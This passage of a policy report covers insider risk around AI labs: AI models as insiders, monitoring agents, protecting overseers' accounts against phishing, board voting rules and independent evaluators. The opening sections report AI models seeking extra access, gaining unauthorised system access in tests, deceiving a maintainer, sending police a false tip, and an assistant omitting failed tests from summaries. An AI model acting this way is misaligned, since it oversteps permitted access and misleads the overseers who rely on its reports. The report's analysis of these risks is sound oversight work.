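Of the insider-risk measures used for staff, access limits carry over best to AI models. Models, like people, can gradually gain more access than they need, which is known as privilege creep. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might persuade a manager that it needs more access to do its work. A model can also let staff get around limits on their own access. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code, an employee may learn from it what is in files they have no permission to open.

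Vetting carries over less well to AI models. Researchers can test a model thousands of times, far more than an employer could test a job applicant, but the model may still behave differently in use. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't show what a model will do outside them. Martin and Mercer imagined in 2025 that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute might one day keep something like criminal records for AI systems. Such records could now include the three incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. They could also include the institute's own case, in which Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer.

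Two-person approval needs the most care, because copies of the same model have more in common than two employees who may share a motive. The copies share all their training, so one approving another's work provides little protection. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check each other. That should help, though Järviniemi and colleagues found the same willingness to attack in models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

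Deterrence may not work on AI models at all. The threat of prison deters some would-be spies, but there is little reason to expect a similar effect on a model. Martin and Mercer would instead try to deter the outsiders who might manipulate the model.

False alarms do less harm when a company monitors AI agents than when it monitors staff. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewers have 1,000 false alarms to check daily, which is a lot of work but doesn't damage anyone's career. A company can therefore read everything an agent writes, which would be intolerable if done to staff. It should still keep agent monitoring separate from staff monitoring, because an agent's records also contain the questions that employees asked it.

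Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen concealed his spying for decades, whereas Anthropic attributes its models' behaviour partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A programme designed to catch patient spies would look for secret loyalties and might miss a model that breaks a rule just to finish its work.

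Models also differ from employees as whistleblowers. Pistillo and colleagues count whistleblowing by a model, in which it reports information without telling its developer or user, as a possible leak. The law protects an employee who blows the whistle in good faith because that person can judge the evidence and answer for a false accusation. A model can't yet be held to account like this, and Claude has already sent the police a false murder tip. It would make more sense for a model to take its concerns to a human overseer, if that overseer is independent of the people the model is reporting.

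### What labs could report about insider threats

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company with a weak plan can comply by describing and following it.

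California's rules on reporting incidents also leave a gap for insider theft. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an insider copied a model for a foreign government and no one was hurt as a result, the developer would not have to report it under these rules.

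Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and to describe all their security measures to the AI Office. They must run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and train staff to recognise insider threats. They must also make a first report of any serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Under the code, retaliation against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities is a sign of a poor risk culture. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

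Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report, organised around an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Labs would state how much their internal models could help someone build a weapon compared with public ones, how they vet staff for high-risk jobs, and how many people they have flagged. They would also report how many people have each kind of access, including access to versions of a model without its usual safety filters. Tests of the labs' defences would include a scenario in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service.

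They recommend sending this part of the report to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious insider where the weaknesses are. That is sensible for details such as detection rules. The total number of investigations is less sensitive, and staff have a legitimate interest in knowing how often their employer investigates people and finds nothing.

Regulators could also ask how many of the people a lab flagged, searched or dismissed had raised a safety concern in the previous year. If 2% of all staff had raised one but 20% of this group had, the regulator would have good reason to look at individual cases. The comparison would show whether the programme disproportionately affected the people whose warnings the regulator most needs to hear. A difference would not prove retaliation, since safety staff handle unusual files and may trigger more alarms for that reason alone.

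## Protecting overseers' accounts, devices and contacts

A lab's insider-risk programme covers its own staff and computers but does little to protect a trustee's personal mailbox or a professor's phone, so these people have to protect many of their accounts themselves. Signing in with a passkey would block the method that TA419 used against AI policy experts, though attackers could still get into an account in other ways.

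### How a passkey defeats a fake sign-in page

A passkey is a cryptographic credential that works only on the genuine site. When someone creates one for a Microsoft account, their phone or computer generates a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. The device keeps the private key and gives Microsoft the public key. Microsoft can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to make one, so a thief who stole the public key could not sign in with it. A hardware security key is a small device that does the same job when plugged into a computer or held against a phone.

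Each sign-in then has four steps:

1. Microsoft sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The owner approves with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address together.
4. Microsoft uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

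If an expert with a passkey had followed TA419's link, the fake sign-in window could have misled them about the page's address, and the page could have passed on a genuine challenge from Microsoft. But the browser would have looked for a passkey belonging to the page's real address and found none. Even if the device had signed the challenge, the signature would have covered the wrong address and Microsoft would have rejected it.

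*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) reports that TA419's software gave the attackers a live view of each sign-in and submitted one-time codes automatically. A passkey signs a challenge from Microsoft instead of producing a code. Attackers can't reuse the signature for a later sign-in, because Microsoft sends a different challenge each time.

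Many passkeys sync through an Apple or Google account, so they appear on a new phone automatically, but someone who takes over that account may be able to get the passkeys too. Nobody can copy a hardware key remotely, so it is the better choice for overseers at high risk. They need two in case they lose one.

### What a passkey leaves open

Many services let people who add a passkey still sign in with their old password and a text-message code. An attacker can then use a fake page to collect the password and code. The owner gets the passkey's full benefit only after switching off the weaker methods, which some services don't allow.

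A passkey also can't protect an account used on an infected computer. Once the owner has signed in, malware can copy the session token or read the mailbox on that machine. Credentials that software uses are exposed in a similar way. The key stolen from METR, for example, worked for anyone who held it, without a sign-in.

Account recovery is another way around a passkey. People lose phones, so services offer other ways back in, often a code sent to a phone number. Hackers took over the SEC's X account this way. An overseer can keep a spare hardware key somewhere safe and remove the phone number from the recovery options if the service allows it.

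An organisation's help desk can usually reset an employee's sign-in, so an attacker may phone it and pretend to be an employee who is locked out. Hackers reportedly did this to the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, in an attack that cost it an estimated $100 million. Attacks by phone may also work slightly better than attacks by email in general. PhishingBox, which sells phishing tests, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which a median of about 2% of people fell for simulated attacks by phone or text message, compared with 1.4% for those by email.

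A help desk can protect itself by never resetting an account during an incoming call. Staff can instead phone the employee back on the number in the personnel records and ask a manager to confirm the request. At a small nonprofit, the help desk may be one colleague who recognises everybody's voice, but that is little protection now that software can clone voices.

### Results from companies that required security keys

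In 2018 Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of their work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. There was no comparison group, and Google has other strong defences, so the keys may not be the only reason. Some takeovers may also have gone unnoticed.

Google's 2019 study of attempts to hijack its users' accounts found that text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks and prompts on a phone stopped 90%. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim. People who buy security keys are probably more careful than average, but that alone is unlikely to explain why none of these users fell victim.

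Hardware keys can protect an account even when its owner is tricked into giving away the password. In 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet security company, received text messages leading to a fake sign-in page, and three typed in their passwords. The attackers still could not get in, because Cloudflare required hardware keys. The same wave of attacks compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations.

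### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations rely on phishing training alongside or instead of security keys. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise if they were in a training group, and only an error message if they were in the control group.

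On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. If ten people at a think tank each independently had a 30% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click would be about 97%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 points would only reduce that to about 96%.

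The trial is weaker evidence about training that people pay attention to. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that very different methods, such as individual coaching, might work much better. They studied a single healthcare organisation and measured only clicks, so they could not tell whether training made people less likely to type in a password or more likely to report an email.

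Two newer studies seem to have conflicting results. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on clicking or reporting. But the control group had only 462 people. With a click rate of around 10%, that gives a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement the size of the hospital's.

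By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) reported that mandatory training halved successful attacks within six months among about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies. All of the employees received training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also varied greatly in how many recipients they fooled, from none to 36%. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from sending less convincing emails later on.

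Training might still help if it focused on the people who click most. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, so the researchers recommend continued attention and technical protection for those who click often. Training pages that explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed the remaining tendency to click again.

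Reporting phishing may be the most useful thing to teach overseers. DomainTools quotes Verizon's 2025 finding that 21% of recently trained users reported simulated phishing, compared with a base rate of 5%. The comparison was not randomised, and Rozema and Davis found no such effect. But they found that in 36–55% of cases somebody reported an email before anyone else clicked on it. One early report could have warned most of the experts TA419 wrote to.

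TA419's first messages contained no links, so the usual advice to inspect links would not have helped. Ho and colleagues think hardware keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, are probably a better use of limited money than training. An AI evaluator with 40 staff could buy keys and also spend an hour training staff on real approaches made to people in similar jobs.

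### Checking a stranger or a familiar voice

Overseers don't have time to check every new contact, so it makes more sense to check when someone asks them to sign in, open a file, share unpublished information or make an urgent decision. The safest way is to phone the person on a number the overseer already had or found on the institution's official website. A number in the suspicious message may lead to the attacker, and a caller can fake the number that appears on the screen.

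Calling back also works against a cloned voice, because the attacker doesn't normally control the real person's phone. People who speak often, such as the members of a safety committee, can agree on a phrase in person and ask for it when a call seems odd. The phrase is safer kept out of email, where an intruder could find it. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call in the voice of the company's chief executive, and the caller hung up when asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

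Confirming through the institution is useful when the overseer doesn't know the sender, or when a hacker may have taken over the sender's real account. The checks on TA419's invitation to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" might have gone as follows.

| Check | What the expert could have done | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The sender | Phoned Lynne Parker on a known number, or asked a mutual colleague for one | Parker would have denied sending it |
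| The institution | Asked which body ran the committee, and phoned that body | The body would not have known of the committee |
| The public record | Looked for the committee's members and charter | Nothing, because TA419 had invented it |
| The document | Opened OneDrive from their own bookmark instead of the link | No shared document |

An agreed phrase would not have helped, because few recipients would have had one with Parker. Public records are not conclusive either. Committees that advise US federal agencies normally have a public charter, but a private group could set up a genuine committee without one. Some of TA419's other emails asked for help with a report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which does exist, so only a call to the committee's staff would have shown whether they wanted the report.

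The email sent in an Anthropic employee's name would have been harder to check, because outsiders can rarely find a phone number for someone at an AI lab. Labs could publish an address where people can ask whether an approach is genuine, and answer within a day.

British guidance also covers approaches through professional networks such as LinkedIn. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, runs a campaign called Think Before You Link, which warns about flattering offers, pressure to act quickly and attempts to move the conversation to another platform. MI5 said in 2021 that hostile states had used fake profiles to approach at least 10,000 people in Britain over five years. The VAGue Focus operators' offer of a paid interview fits this pattern, but so do some genuine offers of consulting work. Before accepting, an adviser could ask who the final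 client is and confirm this with that client.

### Who can get official help

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers people at high risk two services for their personal accounts and devices. Sims explains in the magazine Security Matters that the Account Registration service lets the NCSC alert people to malicious activity on their accounts. The other service, Personal Internet Protection, builds on a system for public bodies that has blocked access to 1.5 million malicious domains. Blocking known sites works best against attacks on many people, so a site that TA419 showed to only a few experts might not have been listed in time to block it.

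In the United States, the main official help is advice. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) after hackers affiliated with the Chinese government broke into phone companies and stole call records. The guidance recommends end-to-end encrypted messaging, phishing-resistant sign-in, a password manager and a PIN on the mobile phone account. CISA addressed it to "highly targeted" people in senior government or political positions, though anyone can follow it.

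Other countries define the people at risk more broadly. NCSC's *Cyber security high risk individuals* lists people who work in politics, academia, journalism and law. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* includes academics and advisers with expertise "in a field of geostrategic interest", which would probably cover AI policy. Both lists only give examples, so the following comparison is approximate.

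| Overseer | UK | US | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator or head of a regulator | Included | Included | Included |
| Junior technical staff at a government institute | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Academic advising on AI policy | Included | Not listed | Probably included |
| Staff of a nonprofit evaluator | Not listed | Not listed | Possibly, as expert advisers |
| Part-time director or trustee of an AI lab | Not listed | Not listed | Included if the company is large and publicly traded |

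Government staff who are not on these lists usually still have an official security team, but nonprofit evaluators and part-time directors may have nobody to help them. The NCSC has written separate guidance for civil society groups, which it says face a heightened threat and often have few resources, but the guidance doesn't provide account monitoring. The British services would also be of little use to METR's staff or Anthropic's trustees, most of whom work in the United States.

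Technology companies provide some of the missing protection. Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is free to anyone with a personal Google account, requires a passkey or security key and limits which other apps can read the owner's data. Microsoft has offered eligible think tanks and nonprofits a free service, AccountGuard, that warns them about attacks by states. An overseer who depends on these programmes is trusting a company that also develops AI, which may be uncomfortable for someone who evaluates Google's models.

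### Personal accounts, families and travel

The NCSC warns that attackers may consider personal accounts easier targets, and advises people to keep work on accounts their employer manages. This is difficult for a part-time director. If the lab provides the laptop, its security team can protect the director, but its monitoring software may also record how the director is investigating the lab. A board could instead pay an outside company to manage its members' devices and report only to the board.

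The encrypted messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp let people link a computer to their account by scanning a code with their phone. An attacker who tricks someone into scanning the wrong code can link their own computer and read new messages without breaking the encryption. According to Wired-Gov's *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting*, the NCSC advises people to check their linked devices regularly and to verify unfamiliar group members independently. It also recommends disappearing messages on personal accounts, but a regulator may be legally required to keep records of official business.

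Relatives often share a tablet, a cloud account or a home network with the overseer, so malware on a teenager's laptop may be enough to give an attacker access to the overseer's devices or accounts. Using a separate computer for work prevents much of this. A caller who has cloned a child's voice could also frighten a parent into acting without thinking, and the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word so they can verify who is calling.

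Travel takes people away from their usual protections, as the Wi-Fi attacks on anti-doping officials showed. An evaluator going to a conference can take a spare laptop with only the files needed for the trip, connect through their own phone, and avoid leaving either device in the hotel room. CISA advises against personal VPNs, which route a person's internet traffic through another company, because that company may be less trustworthy than the network it replaces.

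### Home addresses and physical threats

In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator, and her husband at their home. According to court documents, the man charged with the killings had notebooks listing websites that sell or publish people's addresses. AI overseers have so far faced less violence than politicians, but their addresses are just as easy to buy.

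Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a single state website to ask all registered data brokers to delete their information. Elsewhere, people generally have to contact each broker or pay a service to do it, and repeat the process when their details reappear. Even after brokers delete a person's address, property records may still show it. American federal judges, unlike AI evaluators and trustees, have had a special right since 2022 to get their addresses removed from public view. They gained it after a man killed a judge's son at the family's home.

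NPSA's *Personal Safety and Security for High-Risk Individuals* treats espionage, coercion and physical harm as parts of the same problem, and covers families as well as the people at risk. An overseer who receives a threat should keep the message as evidence and tell the police and their organisation. NPSA's *How could you be targeted online* tells people to take screenshots of suspicious approaches and inform their organisation.

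Organisations can prepare for threats against staff by deciding who will answer a call at night, where a family could stay and who will pay. A large lab can hire guards for a director, but an evaluation nonprofit would probably have to ask its funders for the money. Without a plan, a frightened evaluator may drop the work that provoked the threat.

### A minimum set of measures by role

Every overseer should have a passkey or two hardware keys on their main email accounts, with weaker sign-in methods switched off wherever possible. Two hardware keys typically cost $50 to $120 and take about an hour to set up. Overseers should also keep their software up to date and call back to confirm a risky request before acting on it. Which other measures they need depends on their job.

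| Role | Additional minimum | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at labs | Help-desk resets only after a call back and a manager's confirmation | Someone who loses a key may be locked out for half a day |
| Directors and trustees | Separate laptop and account for board work, an agreed phrase, and removal of home addresses from data brokers | Another device to carry, and several hours a year on removals |
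| Outside evaluators | Labs' material only on managed devices, a spare laptop for travel, and a named person who receives reports of odd approaches | Perhaps $1,000 per laptop, plus staff time |
| Regulators and their staff | Official accounts for all official business, including messages | Slower than texting, and less convenient when travelling |
| Policy advisers | Hardware keys on personal email, and confirmation of invitations through the institution | Slower replies, and the occasional offended host |

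Staff time is likely to be a bigger expense than equipment. Two security keys each for 40 people would cost an evaluation organisation about $4,000 at $50 per key. If each person also spent 15 minutes a week checking people who approach them, that would total ten hours of staff time a week. Policy advisers who work alone may find the checking hardest, because nobody else can do it for them.

Labs have an interest in paying for some of this protection, since evaluators hold the labs' secrets. But a lab that managed an evaluator's devices could see what the evaluator was about to publish. It would be better for labs to pay into a common fund and for evaluators to choose their own security provider.

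## Making oversight decisions that survive one deceived person

Hardware keys and call-backs make it harder to deceive an overseer, but some attempts will still succeed. The harm the successful ones cause depends partly on how overseers make decisions.

### Five directors and one vote

Suppose five directors vote on whether to release a model, and an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving nobody is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of deceiving at least one. One director is enough to leak a secret or block a decision that has to be unanimous. To swing a majority, the attacker has to deceive three or more:

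P(3 or more) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each director, the chance of deceiving a majority of a five-member board is about 0.9%. A larger board is harder to swing but more likely to leak. With nine directors, the chance of deceiving a majority falls to about 0.09%, while the chance of deceiving at least one rises to 61%.

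The 0.9% applies only if all five directors would otherwise have voted against the release. If two already favour it for honest reasons, the attacker needs to deceive only one of the other three, and the chance of deceiving at least one is 27%. An attacker who knows how the directors are leaning can also concentrate on the undecided ones, so spying on the board can make a later deception easier even if the spying itself changes nothing.

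Now suppose all five directors rely on the same briefing, and there is a 5% chance that someone has falsified it well enough to deceive them all. The risk of a swung majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

| What the attacker wants | Directors needed | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leak a secret or block a unanimous vote | 1 | 41% | 44% |
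| To swing a majority | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| To win a unanimous approval | 5 | 0.001% | 5% |

Requiring unanimity makes a wrongful approval almost impossible if the directors judge independently, but it hardly helps if they all rely on the same briefing. In that case, training them to be more suspicious of strangers doesn't help much either. Halving each director's 10% chance of being deceived individually would lower the risk of a deceived majority only from 5.8% to 5.1%, while halving the risk of a false briefing would lower it to 3.3%.

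A voting rule should also depend on which mistake is worse. Unanimity suits a decision to publish model weights, because nobody can undo the publication. It would be a bad rule for taking a dangerous model offline, because one deceived director could keep the model running. A single director could instead be allowed to order a short halt, and a majority would have to vote to extend it.

### Sources that everyone shares

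The most obvious shared source is the company's own presentation. Even honest executives may present a test result that somebody below them altered, and a safety committee without its own staff has few ways to find out.

An AI assistant can have the same effect less visibly. If five directors separately ask the same model to summarise a 300-page safety report, and the model leaves out a failed test each time, all five will miss it. They may take their agreement as confirmation. The risk is greater if the assistant is the model under review or is closely related to it.

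Time pressure makes such dependence more likely. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent without any human understanding behind them. A well-written safety report used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, but it may no longer be.

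A second briefing, prepared by different people from different records, would cut the risk of a swung majority to about 1.1%, if each briefing has an independent 5% chance of being false and the directors always resolve conflicts between the two correctly. But in nearly one decision in ten, exactly one briefing would be false, and the directors would need time and expertise to find out which.

### Separate routes to the evidence

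Two reviews of the same document do not count as separate sources. In October 2026, three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers who rely on a single document can catch weak reasoning, but probably not a convincing false figure.

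For the following month's review, Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A board that received both Anthropic's and METR's views would know to ask whether the models had crossed that threshold.

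Directors can also look at raw test results. Nobody on a board will read 2,000 transcripts, but if 100 of them show sabotage that the summary omits, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The directors or their staff have to draw the sample themselves, since a lab that chose the 60 could leave out the bad ones. They also need someone who can recognise sabotage in a transcript. Each additional reader makes the transcripts harder to keep secret, because a spy could steal that reader's account.

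A second team can repeat the work behind the most consequential findings. When the OPCW's chemical weapons inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least two laboratories test them. An intruder who altered the results at one laboratory, such as the one in Spiez, would produce a disagreement instead of a false finding. Duplication costs money and takes weeks, and few teams can evaluate the most advanced AI models. METR is working inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz lists it among OpenAI's assessors, so a single break-in at METR could affect oversight of both companies.

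Publishing the evidence would let anyone act as the second team. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on evaluators' opaque judgement. The objection is that some evidence would help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's research. As a compromise, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

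### Written reasons and records of contacts

If each director writes down their reasons before the meeting, an investigator can later see where a mistake came from. For example, the written reasons might show that three directors relied on the same graph. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five seats, decides many matters by written vote and publishes the members' votes and comments. When OpenAI's staff turned against its directors in 2023, the directors had very little published reasoning to point to.

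Barrett and colleagues propose a more demanding version, in which a decision-maker must argue that they understand enough to decide. They would show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and they would list what they don't understand. Someone who had only read an AI summary would probably struggle. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given its tests to a real decision-maker. Written reasons take hours to write and are a tempting target for theft, because they show which argument persuaded each person.

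A log of outside contacts can reveal a campaign that no single director would notice. For example, it could show that three directors heard from the same unfamiliar consultant in one week. In formal hearings, American agencies have to put private approaches from interested parties on the public record. A lab's board could keep its log confidential and make one official responsible for comparing the entries. It should record contacts with whistleblowers separately so that the log doesn't help expose them.

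### Jobs, money and rotation

A job offer can influence an evaluator without deceiving anyone. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. He argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his invented example, a lab offers an evaluator a job at four times their current salary during an evaluation. He also argues that the standard can't stop a lab from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

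After leaving the government, a senior American bank examiner must wait a year before working for a bank they were recently in charge of examining. A similar rule for AI overseers would have delayed Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's Trust to an executive post. It would also deter applicants, because many people who understand AI models expect to work at a lab at some point. An evaluator could pay staff during the waiting period, though that would be expensive at AI salaries.

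Rotation limits how long a friendship or a hidden pressure can influence the same decisions. The lead partner auditing a listed American company has to hand over after five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally moves them after seven years at most. AI labs change faster than power plants, so a newcomer may need months to learn how a lab's systems work, while depending heavily on explanations from its staff. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

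### Time to discover a deception

Many deceptions depend on a decision being made before anyone checks, so a waiting period can help. If people had a 5% chance per day (an illustrative figure) of discovering a false report, they would discover it within 14 days 51% of the time and within 60 days 95% of the time. But a false report that nobody examines may survive any delay, so the waiting period should include a scheduled check.

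Two recent proposals would create such a pause to slow AI development, but evaluators could also use the time to repeat a suspicious test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A delay costs the lab revenue, and the lab may lose its lead over competitors. Delaying safety fixes can also do harm, so they should be exempt.

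The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Someone who wanted a model released would not need to deceive the evaluators, because delivering the data late might be enough. If release required explicit approval, the developer would gain nothing by stalling, but an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months.

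### What Illinois and New York require

Illinois passed the first American state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers the developer's procedures, so a company could pass it and still misjudge whether a model was safe.

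New York's RAISE Act does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment. California's law is similar. In both states, developers decide whether to use an evaluator, which one, and on what terms, so neither law provides an auditor for the state to vet or protect.

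In Illinois, too, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, objected that an early version would have let his next-door neighbour do the job. Legislators then added rules on who qualifies. In the version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in AI safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

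These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. The audit section sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the developer, and it does not provide for a public body to vet auditors or screen them for pressure from a foreign state.

The same text lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, or make auditors read documents on the company's premises. That leaves less for an intruder to find in an auditor's mailbox. But an auditor without copies may be unable to prove later that someone showed them an altered file. An independent body could keep a digital fingerprint of each document without holding the document itself. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

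The audit report must also list the people who worked on it, and the developer must publish the report with any permitted redactions, so a phisher may learn whom to target. The audit section sets no security standard for the auditor's accounts beyond whatever the developer imposes.

State officials may have to depend on the developer's redacted version of the audit report. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit. The developer has to describe and justify what it removes, but if it removed too much, the same document would mislead every official. Allowing one cleared official to compare the two versions would reduce that risk with little loss of secrecy.

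### Evaluators who work inside labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with testing and auditing. These are still proposals, and the existing arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary.

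Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is the greatest weakness of the voluntary version. A lab could end an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding, or the evaluator could soften a finding to keep its access.

At present, evaluators mostly handle their own vetting and security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background and reference checks, mock questioning for new staff, and a requirement to sign in with passkeys or hardware keys. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers working on it know which company made it. A spy who deceived a randomly chosen METR employee might therefore learn little.

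Attackers have already tested these defences. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in May 2026 hackers, apparently after money, had probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to its staff. METR heard about the campaign from a tip, then switched off nearly all its public services and its own access to sensitive data. During the same period, a bug exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug, and has since hired a head of security. A government could offer evaluators warnings and emergency help without having any say in their findings.

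Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. That partnership is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab.

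An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good evidence that the way auditors are paid matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Assigning AI evaluators at random would be harder because so few are qualified, but paying them from a common fund would not be.

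Working inside a lab makes evaluators easier to influence in some ways. Those who eat lunch with the engineers may start to share their assumptions or hesitate to embarrass a friend. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

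Access also makes evaluators harder to deceive. An executive or an intruder could falsify the one report an outsider receives, but an evaluator working inside the lab can also open the logs and ask the engineer who ran the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedding evaluators probably reduces the risk that they rely on false evidence but increases the risk that they become too loyal to the lab. Part of the evaluation team could stay outside, with no social contact with the lab, and challenge the embedded members' conclusions before publication.

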